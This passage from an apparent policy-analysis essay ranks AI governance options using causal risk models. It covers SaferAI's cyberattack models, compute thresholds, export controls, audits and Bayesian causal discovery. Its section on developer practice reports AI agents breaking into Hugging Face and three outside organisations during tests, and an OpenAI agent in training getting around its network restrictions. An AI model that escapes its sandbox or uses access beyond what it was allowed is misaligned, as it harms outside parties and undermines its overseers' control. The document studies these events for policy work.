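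Certification is also the only policy in the example, so there is nothing to rank it against. Meyer describes the comparison that a ranking would need: extract models from several experts, apply the same policy to each, and see whether it lowers risk in one and raises it in another. The results would fill one row of a loss table like the invented one, with a column for each expert's model. Meyer reports no such comparison. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer suggests regulatory compute thresholds and liability rules as future subjects, says that adversarial testing and empirical validation still need to be done, and advises against using the program without human review.

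### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

The nonprofit SaferAI has put more effort into the numbers and kept to a narrower subject. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculate

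$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The categories they start from allow 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors above, and break the probability of success down into the steps of an attack.
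3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, in practice benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution for annual harm.

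The network starts with the benchmark score, with arrows from it to the number of attackers, the attempts, the attack steps and the damage. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through the victim's network. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so the network multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

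Some steps involve several methods. If the attacker can try every method, the network combines their probabilities as noisy-OR does. If the attacker needs all of them, the network multiplies the probabilities. A third type of node covers cases where trying one method rules out the others.

If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, expected harm would roughly double, because the factors are multiplied (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

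For step 5, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. It has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between. A language model playing five invented experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, even though it had predicted a much smaller rise in total risk than the human experts did for the ransomware scenario.

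Murray and colleagues sent twelve baseline probabilities to one expert reviewer, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that review catches gross errors, at least when the reviewer is careful.

The table lists the nine scenarios and shows whether expected harm rises or falls in each when attackers have the best AI available in October 2025. The scale of attacker levels runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5).

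| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Rises, by the most of the nine |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Rises |
| Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Rises |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | OC3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | OC3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Falls |
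| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | OC4 | Rises |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | OC4 | Rises |
| State espionage | OC5 | Falls |

The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The two decreases are also doubtful. The language model's rationale for them was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. When a baseline has a long tail of very high values, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed.

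If AI could solve all the benchmark tasks, estimated harm would again be considerably higher. The increases come mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest influence. Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI lets ransomware attackers move up to bigger targets. The results were mixed for infrastructure, where the number of attackers increased more for large sites but the number of successful attacks increased less.

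The results will soon be out of date. An analyst can represent a newer AI system by changing the benchmark score at the top of the network, but only up to the hardest task that the experts considered. Once AI systems can solve that task, further progress doesn't change the estimate.

### Sources of uncertainty in the cyber models

Much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data on how often each step of an attack succeeds, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet or never notice them. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. All four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty about total harm, so resolving any one of them would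 still leave the total uncertain.

In each run of the simulation, SaferAI picks one expert and draws all the numbers from that expert's answers. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection. Correlation between the numbers can change expected loss even when their averages stay the same, as with the two uncertain entries in the compute graph earlier.

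All of this is parameter uncertainty, because every expert fills in the same graph for a given scenario. An expert who thinks AI will help defenders as much as attackers can't add an arrow for that effect and can only give lower numbers. The graphs also have no arrow between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues accept that more people would probably attack if attacks worked more often.

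That missing arrow matters more for comparing policies than for estimating current risk. If a policy halves the chance that an attack succeeds, the network's estimate of expected harm also halves. But if a fifth of the attackers then give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile, expected harm falls to 40% of its old level instead of 50%. A policy that works by locking up attackers doesn't have this extra effect, so the network would underrate the first policy compared with the second.

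The models count only economic damage, in dollars, even though attacks on infrastructure can kill people. They also rely on expert estimates of average values, so they probably miss some of the harm from rare, enormous attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

Unlike most models of AI risk, these make predictions that can be checked in the near future. One predicts a substantial rise in attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect that security companies could detect a rise that large. If it didn't happen, the model's estimates or structure would need to be re-examined. Even a correct forecast would provide little evidence about the effects of policies, because models with different structures can fit the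 same data.

### Adding policies to the cyber models

SaferAI's models include neither safeguards on the AI systems nor defenders who respond. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, because people still bypass the safeguards on even the most advanced systems. They leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. These assumptions may be reasonable for a warning about risk, but they remove most of the variables a government could act on.

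Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It has to apply only to the harm that AI adds, since attackers without AI can still do what they did before. If *q* is the probability of access, H₀ the annual harm without AI and H₁ the harm with it, then

$$\text{expected harm} = H_0 + q\,(H_1 - H_0)$$

Suppose AI doubles harm from 1 to 2, and every attacker currently has access to AI. A rule on safeguards that halves access would lower harm to 1.5. A rule that makes companies fix known security holes, halving attackers' chance of getting in, would lower it to 1, because it also stops attacks that don't use AI. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would have to estimate both effects and include the costs. But that comparison would rank policies using a causal model, and the network would need only a few more variables.

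Related work has got a little further with assessing safeguards and ranking the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Barrett and others (2025) to combine evidence about threats and about how well safeguards work into one estimate of the remaining risk. They also describe a study by Rodriguez and others (2025), which drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. Experts identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources each of those steps takes. The resulting ranking helps a security team decide which steps to defend, but it doesn't rank policies, because AI may have made a step much easier and left governments with no affordable way to make it hard again.

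### Thresholds and broad bands

Many risk estimates are meant to support a threshold, a level of risk above which a developer should not release a system. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also had thresholds in mind in their work on AI-enabled cyber threats.

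Ranking policies can require less accuracy from a model than checking whether a system meets a safety threshold. A model that overstates the damage from each attack by a factor of ten may put a safe system on the wrong side of the threshold. But if two policies both work by reducing the number of successful attacks, the error multiplies the harm under each by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If one policy costs more than the other, the ranking also depends on the size of the harm, and the error can change it.

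In all three graphs in the invented example, the chance of harm is 10% if the government does nothing, so the risk is above or below any given threshold in all of them. But the best policy differs between graphs. So experts' agreement about the level of risk is poor evidence that they would agree about what to do.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood, which span orders of magnitude, instead of precise numbers. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse. It then places the result in one of the bands and combines the band with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten levels of risk.

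When experts can't tell a 4% risk from an 8% risk, broad bands avoid the false precision of decimals, but they work poorly for comparing policies with similar effects. In the compute graph, options A, B and C leave risks of 4%, 8% and 7%. A band from 1% to 10% would contain all three, even though A leaves half as much risk as B. Bands could still be used to identify a policy that cuts risk to a hundredth of its previous level.

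Results near the edge of a band can mislead in the opposite way. A policy that lowers a risk from 10.5% to 9.5% would move it down a band, while one that lowers a risk from 9% to 2% would appear to have no effect.

### Scoring policies without a causal model

Von Maydell (2025) compares policy options for governing AI in Europe, using multi-criteria scoring instead of a causal network. In this method, an analyst lists criteria such as effectiveness, cost and political feasibility, weights them, scores every option on each, and adds up the weighted scores. This always produces a ranking, and it can include considerations such as legitimacy that are hard to express as a probability of harm.

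The effectiveness score then has to summarize the causal disagreement. In the loss table, the effect of licensing (option A) ranges from 6 units less expected loss to 4 units more, depending on the graph. A panel that gives licensing six out of ten for effectiveness has combined these views, but readers can't tell how from the score.

Analysts usually test a scoring exercise by changing the weights. Suppose audits score 8 for effectiveness and 4 for ease of adoption, while security standards score 5 and 8. If *w* is the weight on effectiveness and 1 − *w* the weight on ease, audits get 4 + 4*w* and standards get 8 − 3*w*. Audits rank first only if effectiveness gets more than 57% of the weight. This helps when people disagree about what matters, but it doesn't test the effectiveness scores of 8 and 5, which are the ones that depend on how AI causes harm.

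Criteria can also overlap. A law that is hard to enforce is less effective as a result, so an exercise that scores both enforceability and effectiveness may penalise it twice. In a causal network, the chance that licensing works enters the calculation only once. An analyst can vary the scores as well as the weights, but if licensing leads developers to move training runs abroad, its scores for effectiveness, enforceability and economic cost should all change together, and working out by how much would require a causal model.

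## The disputed links between compute, developers, regulation and harm

The compute, practice and displacement graphs differ in a few arrows, and there is now evidence on each of them, though its quality varies widely. Researchers have measured fairly directly how training compute affects what models can do. To rank policies, we most need to know how a rule changes developers' behaviour and how much harm that change prevents, but measurements of these effects are much scarcer.

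### From training compute to dangerous capability

Few people dispute that more compute makes better models. The disagreement is about how far a limit on the largest training runs would hold back dangerous abilities, since developers can also improve their methods or use more compute to run a model after training it.

Compute matters most for the very best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro. They separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Ten times the compute was enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low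 score fell by a factor of 50. This fall is probably the more relevant result for legislators who license large training runs, because they want to control a fixed dangerous ability.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of two to six a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate of 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on the falling price of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and estimates a factor of six, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much capability improves with extra compute, which the paper estimates from only three families of four models each.

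Suppose a law requires a license for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute). If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer can match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous runs would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

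In the compute graph, licensing cuts the probability of a large run from 0.9 to 0.3. This removes 60 × (0.11 − *h*) units of loss, where *h* is the probability of harm without a large run. With *h* at 0.01, licensing removes 6 units. If smaller runs become dangerous and *h* rises to 0.06, it removes only 3 units, the same as option C in the loss table.

The efficiency figures may overstate what a small developer can do. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that the innovations they didn't test would multiply that gain by less than ten. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as compute grows,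 above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 8 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for large runs are extrapolations. If they are right, limiting compute also limits much of the benefit of better algorithms, which favours licensing.

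*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a problem for this argument. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because developers kept making their runs larger. A license law would give researchers more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, so the past pattern might not hold, which is another example of the Lucas critique.

The fiftyfold fall that Mertens and colleagues found includes the effects of better data and fine-tuning as well as architecture. Some developers also train small models on the output of a larger "teacher" model. If much of the progress in small models comes from large teachers, licensing large training runs would slow that progress too, after a delay.

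A compute threshold that covers only initial training can also miss later improvements. The Chinese company Z.ai attributed every gain in its GLM-5.3 model to further training of the base model it had already used for GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If the company's account of its own product is accurate, a law that counted only the base model's compute would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same.

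Users can get some extra capability from a model by letting it work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes an OpenAI model that succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a larger budget, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the failures can't lower a score, so some of that gain may be luck.

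A larger budget doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network with strong defences. Two recent OpenAI models took control in every completed run, at median costs of $168 and $429, while an older model failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders took part, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, these sums are tiny compared with the cost of training such a model, and a training license does not restrain someone who already has access to the trained model.

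### How long a capability stays with a few companies

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows roughly how long rules that cover only a few closed developers could keep a capability scarce.

It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is closing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026, while its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025. On cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put the best open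 model 6 to 7 months behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put one open model 93 days behind and another 177 days behind in early December.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 could still be only a few months behind, because closed models have improved so fast that their capabilities can change greatly in that time.

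Once a developer has released the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. Open models can also be cheap to use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports on tests in which an open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated attacks, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The gap in objectives met was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 and OpenAI's model met 27. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could attack browser flaws before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per flaw.

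Option A (licensing) ranks higher if dangerous capabilities depend on very large training runs and stay with the companies that can afford them. If those capabilities spread to others within six months, licensing mostly delays the danger. The delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare, so measures that help them do so also rank higher.

### From compute restrictions to displacement

The dispute over the displacement graph is about the size of *u*, the probability that licensing moves a large run to unregulated developers. Option A ranks below Option C once *u* exceeds 0.15.

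The closest real-world case is the US restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. Epoch AI's data on individual models show what Chinese developers have since achieved with fairly little compute. The index in the table measures general capability. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (range) |
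|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 (146–158) |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 141 (135–148) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 (145–155) |

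Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, using about an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, ordinary progress over that period would explain a factor of about 2.3. The rest could come from learning from other companies' models, more extensive post-training, or errors in the compute estimates. The ranges of the two scores also overlap considerably.

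Smuggled chips, domestic chips and efficient training can all weaken export controls, but an analyst would have to represent them differently. Smuggling lowers the probability that the controls work, and better enforcement can raise it again. Domestic chips add a supply that may persist after the government lifts the controls. Efficient training raises the probability of harm from training runs too small to reach any threshold. Comparing finished models can't separate these effects, and an estimate of the number of smuggled chips wouldn't by itself show how many training runs the controls had prevented.

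Good Chinese models are also weaker evidence for displacement than they seem, because Chinese developers would have trained models without export controls and would keep doing so if another country introduced licenses. Suppose the probability of a dangerous run outside the rules is 0.30 without licensing and 0.35 with it. Licensing then adds only 0.05 through displacement, but an observer who sees only the 0.35 could blame licensing for all of it. To estimate *u*, we have to work out what foreign developers would have done without the restriction. Export controls deny chips to companies that are already abroad, whereas licensing might persuade domestic companies to leave, so the response to export controls is weak evidence of the response to licensing.

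Developers might also avoid a rule without moving abroad, for example by splitting up their systems to stay below a threshold. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that they do, but he measured engineering students, not AI companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models. If reviews become burdensome, a developer could avoid them by releasing its model's weights.

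If the displacement arrow is strong, policies that work regardless of who trained the model become more attractive, such as fixing security holes in hospitals and power companies. So do agreements that bring more countries under the same rules. Option C does better in the loss table, but that result depends on the assumption that security standards drive nobody away, which may favor C too much if the standards are expensive.

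### From rules to developer practice

The value of option B depends on whether rules make developers more careful. In the practice graph, if *p* is the probability of weak practice under audits, B's expected loss is 2.5 + 12.5*p*. This equals C's expected loss of 7 when *p* is 0.36. C is therefore better unless audits move at least 40% of the developers with weak practice into strong practice.

The best measurements of compliance cover voluntary commitments rather than laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of commitments the companies began making in 2023. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

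A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document by the end of 2024. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details, so the 17% may well be too low. A company can also publish a good policy and not follow it, which would make its score too high.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare companies' practices before and after the commitments, so even perfect scores wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and companies that signed early also tended to score higher. The commitments may have worked best on those companies, or careful companies may be more likely to join safety groups and sign commitments, just as careful developers volunteer for audits.

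The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 have more legal backing. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both lead companies to produce the kind of document Wang and colleagues looked for, so scores on a similar test would probably rise even if the companies' practices didn't change. A better test would compare developers just above and just below a law's size threshold, before and after the law took effect, though this comparison would fail if companies adjusted their size to escape the law.

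Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and concluded that AI developers' emerging practices often depart from established methods and may even undermine them. If so, a rule requiring companies to follow their own frameworks could achieve full compliance but reduce harm only modestly.

Competition can weaken a commitment too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This suggests that rivals' progress affects a developer's own practice, an effect missing from all three graphs. One company's decision isn't enough to tell how strong the effect is. But if it is strong,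 a rule that binds all the main competitors may achieve much more than the same rule adopted by one of them, because no company would have to choose between caution and keeping up with the others. Compulsory audits would then rank higher relative to voluntary ones, at least until foreign rivals catch up.

Developers outside a country's rules can still take safety precautions. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights to finish safety work. The displacement graph assigns a 0.21 probability of harm to a run by an unregulated developer and 0.11 to a run by a regulated one. If more unregulated developers took such precautions, that difference would shrink, and so would the penalty for displacement.

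### From developer practice to harm

Several incidents in 2026 did not start with a company deploying a model, although most proposals for audits assume that deployment is when a model becomes dangerous to outsiders.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent that was still in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside service, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

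A graph in which all harm passes through deployment can't represent these events. It needs another arrow, from practice during training and testing directly to harm. Omitting that arrow assumes zero direct influence, and one clear case is enough to refute that assumption. To estimate how strong the arrow should be, we would also need to know how many tests and training runs passed without trouble, and how many similar incidents went unnoticed or undisclosed.

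The addition could change the ranking. With no action, expected loss in the practice graph is 10. Suppose *x* units of it come from training and testing, and that audits before deployment halve only the rest. The expected loss of B is then

$$\frac{10 - x}{2} + x = 5 + \frac{x}{2}$$

If *x* is 2, B scores 6 and is still better than C. If *x* is above 4, C is better, assuming security standards still bring the total down to 7. The standards might lower it further, because a rule about isolating test systems applies before a model is finished. The government could also improve B by requiring an audit before risky tests begin, not just before deployment.

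At least one study has estimated how a developer's decision about access affects security. It covered 13 large American firms to which Anthropic gave early access to a powerful model for finding software flaws, according to a summary reproduced by Mediafax. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't use the model, but the gain was about 40% compared with 26 large firms from outside China. The size of the estimate therefore depends heavily on the comparison group. Anthropic also chose the firms, and more disclosed flaws don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. The result still gives some support to letting defenders use new models before everyone else.

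Releasing a model's weights can prevent harm as well as cause it. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. A causal network with an arrow from open weights to attacks therefore also needs one from open weights to defence. Without it, the network will overstate the benefits of policies that suppress open models.

### From incidents back to rules and developers

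An incident can make the next one less likely if developers respond to it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

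The order of events suggests that incidents change companies' behaviour. But the models were also becoming much better at hacking, which gave the companies another reason to pause, so we can't attribute the pauses to the incidents alone. We also don't know how much harm the pauses prevented. The September incident came after OpenAI's first pause, so the changes made by then weren't enough to prevent every incident.

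Defenders can respond before any harm occurs. Help Net Security reports that after AISI's tests on its simulated network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. On the link from incidents to regulation, Paz argues that a single prominent failure could prompt a wave of new rules, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

If this feedback is strong, incident reporting becomes more valuable, and so does option C, which includes it. Suppose that C's expected loss of 7 is split equally between two halves of the period, that an early warning arrives with probability 0.5, and that the response to it halves the loss in the second half. C's expected loss is then about 3.5 + 3.5 × 0.75 = 6.1. But some companies disclose incidents and pause without a reporting rule, so only part of that improvement is due to C, and the expected loss for no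 action should fall as well.

Competition limits this feedback too. Leading companies that pause for two weeks while their rivals continue may lose up to two weeks of a lead that is only a few months long. A company that expects this will prefer a short pause, or one that its rivals must also observe.

### How the evidence fits the three graphs

The compute graph fits the results on the best models. Compute explains most of their performance, many algorithmic gains seem to need large training runs, and the older model failed AISI's test no matter how many attempts it was given. The graph fits less well with the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and with gains made after initial training. An analyst who keeps the graph should at least assume that the danger from smaller runs grows over time.

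The practice graph fits the incidents, which happened because of how companies tested and trained their models. It also assumes that practice differs between developers, and Wang and colleagues scored them from 13% to 83%. It lacks evidence that audits would turn weak practice into strong practice, or that companies with higher scores cause less harm. It also needs the direct arrow from training and testing to harm, as do the compute and displacement graphs if they are to cover the same incidents.

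For the displacement graph, there is good evidence that capable developers exist beyond the reach of any one government, but poor evidence that licensing would create more of them. If foreign developers would have made the dangerous runs anyway, licensing at home (option A) achieves little, and its expected loss is close to the 10 for no action. The loss of 14 in the table applies only if licensing makes matters worse by moving runs to developers who handle them less safely. The lag of open-weight models is much better evidence that licensing achieves little over several years than that it does harm.

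## Learning the causal structure from data

So far the weighing of evidence for the compute, practice and displacement graphs has been informal. Bayes' rule gives a formal way to do it. If *G* is a causal graph and *D* is the data, then

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(G) \times P(D \mid G)$$

P(*G*) is the prior probability of the graph, which experts can supply. P(*D* | *G*) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of these data if the graph is right. Multiplying the two for every graph and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, a set of structure weights that takes the data into account.

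In the invented example, suppose the government licenses large training runs (option A) for one period and no harm occurs. The probability of no harm was 0.96 under the compute graph, 0.91 under the practice graph and 0.86 under the displacement graph. If the three graphs started with equal weights, their weights become 35%, 33% and 32%, in the same order. After ten such periods, they would be 52%, 31% and 17%. Starting from equal weights, a single period with harm would instead have given 15%, 33% and 52%.

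Usually the numbers in a graph's tables are also unknown. The marginal likelihood then averages over all the values *θ* that the tables could have:

$$P(D \mid G) = \int P(D \mid \theta, G)\, p(\theta \mid G)\, d\theta$$

The marginal likelihood penalises needless arrows because it is an average fit, not the best possible fit. Each extra arrow adds entries to a table, and most values those entries could take fit the data badly. An arrow raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the predictions enough to make up for those bad fits.

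Suppose audits are voluntary and a researcher has records of 20 developers. Two of the ten audited developers and six of the ten unaudited ones had an incident. With a standard prior equivalent to four observations, a graph with an arrow between audits and incidents has a marginal likelihood only 1.7 times that of a graph with no arrow. With 60 developers and the same incident rates, the ratio is 31.

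### Graphs that fit equally well

It makes no difference to those ratios which way the arrow points. Any joint distribution of two variables can be written in either order:

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The graphs X → Y and Y → X fit every dataset equally well, and statisticians call them Markov equivalent. If the three possible graphs for audits and incidents start with equal weights, the data on 20 developers give each direction a probability of 38% and no arrow 23%. With data on 60 developers, those probabilities become 49% and 2%. More data would bring both directions closer to 50% but would never favor one over the other.

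The effect of making audits compulsory depends on the direction of causation. If audits prevent incidents, compulsory audits would cut the incident rate among unaudited developers from 60% to 20%. If instead developers avoid auditors after an incident, compulsory audits would not change that rate.

With three or more variables, data can settle the direction of some arrows. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, explain that two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with two parents that are not themselves joined. Suppose large training runs and weak practice both cause incidents and are otherwise unrelated. Among developers that had an incident, the two will be related, because if there was no large run, weak practice becomes the more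 likely explanation. Neither a chain of arrows nor a common cause produces that pattern. Other directions have to come from experiments or outside knowledge, such as the fact that an incident in March can't have caused an audit in February.

### Too many graphs to list

Each pair among three variables can have an arrow in either direction or none, which gives 27 graphs. Two of these contain a loop, leaving 25. The number of graphs without loops rises to 543 for four variables and 29,281 for five. Moreira, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian causal discovery for policy decision making*, give 3,781,503 for six and point out that with 25 variables there are more graphs than atoms in the universe.

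With five variables, it is still feasible to score every possible graph. Moreira and colleagues did this using simulated data on family structure, income, schooling, unemployment and mental health. The graph that generated the data was among the most probable, but 19 others, often with some arrows reversed, had similar probabilities.

For larger problems, researchers usually sample graphs by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program moves randomly from graph to graph, following rules that make it visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each move only compares the current graph with a proposed one, so the program doesn't have to add up the scores of all graphs. The simplest version changes one arrow at a time and can get stuck at a graph whose neighbours all fit the data badly.

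The order MCMC algorithm samples orderings of the variables rather than graphs. A variable's parents must come before it in the ordering, so no loop can arise and the program can score each variable's parents separately. But a graph counts once for every ordering it fits. With three variables, the graph with no arrows starts with six times the weight of the chain X → Y → Z, because it fits all six orderings and the chain fits only one. Partition MCMC sorts the variables into layers instead. Each graph corresponds to exactly one such sorting, which removes the bias.

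*A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Causal Effects from Observational Data* (Pensar, Talvitie and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for exact calculation that is practical for up to about 20 variables, but each additional variable more than triples the computation.

### IDA: a set of possible effects

To compare policies, we need the effect of each intervention, and the graph is only a means to that. Maathuis and colleagues' method, called IDA, estimates effects without settling on one graph. It has three steps:

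1. Test which variables remain associated when others are held fixed, and use the results to find a class of equivalent graphs.
2. List the sets of parents that the policy variable could have in that class.
3. For each set, estimate the effect of the policy variable on the outcome, adjusting for those parents.

The adjustment uses the backdoor formula, in which *z* runs over the values of the parents:

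$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

For audits, this means comparing audited and unaudited developers at each level of carelessness, then averaging each group's results across the levels, weighted by how common each level is among all developers. In the earlier example with careless developers, both averages are 26%. If the outcome is a parent of the policy variable, the effect is zero.

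Maathuis and colleagues work through a case with four variables and an outcome, where the data don't determine the direction of three arrows. Of the eight ways to direct them, four belong to the equivalence class. In those four graphs, the variable of interest has either no parents or one of two other variables as its only parent, so IDA returns three estimates of its effect. The estimate closest to zero is a lower bound on the size of the effect. If all three have the same sign, they also give the direction of the effect.

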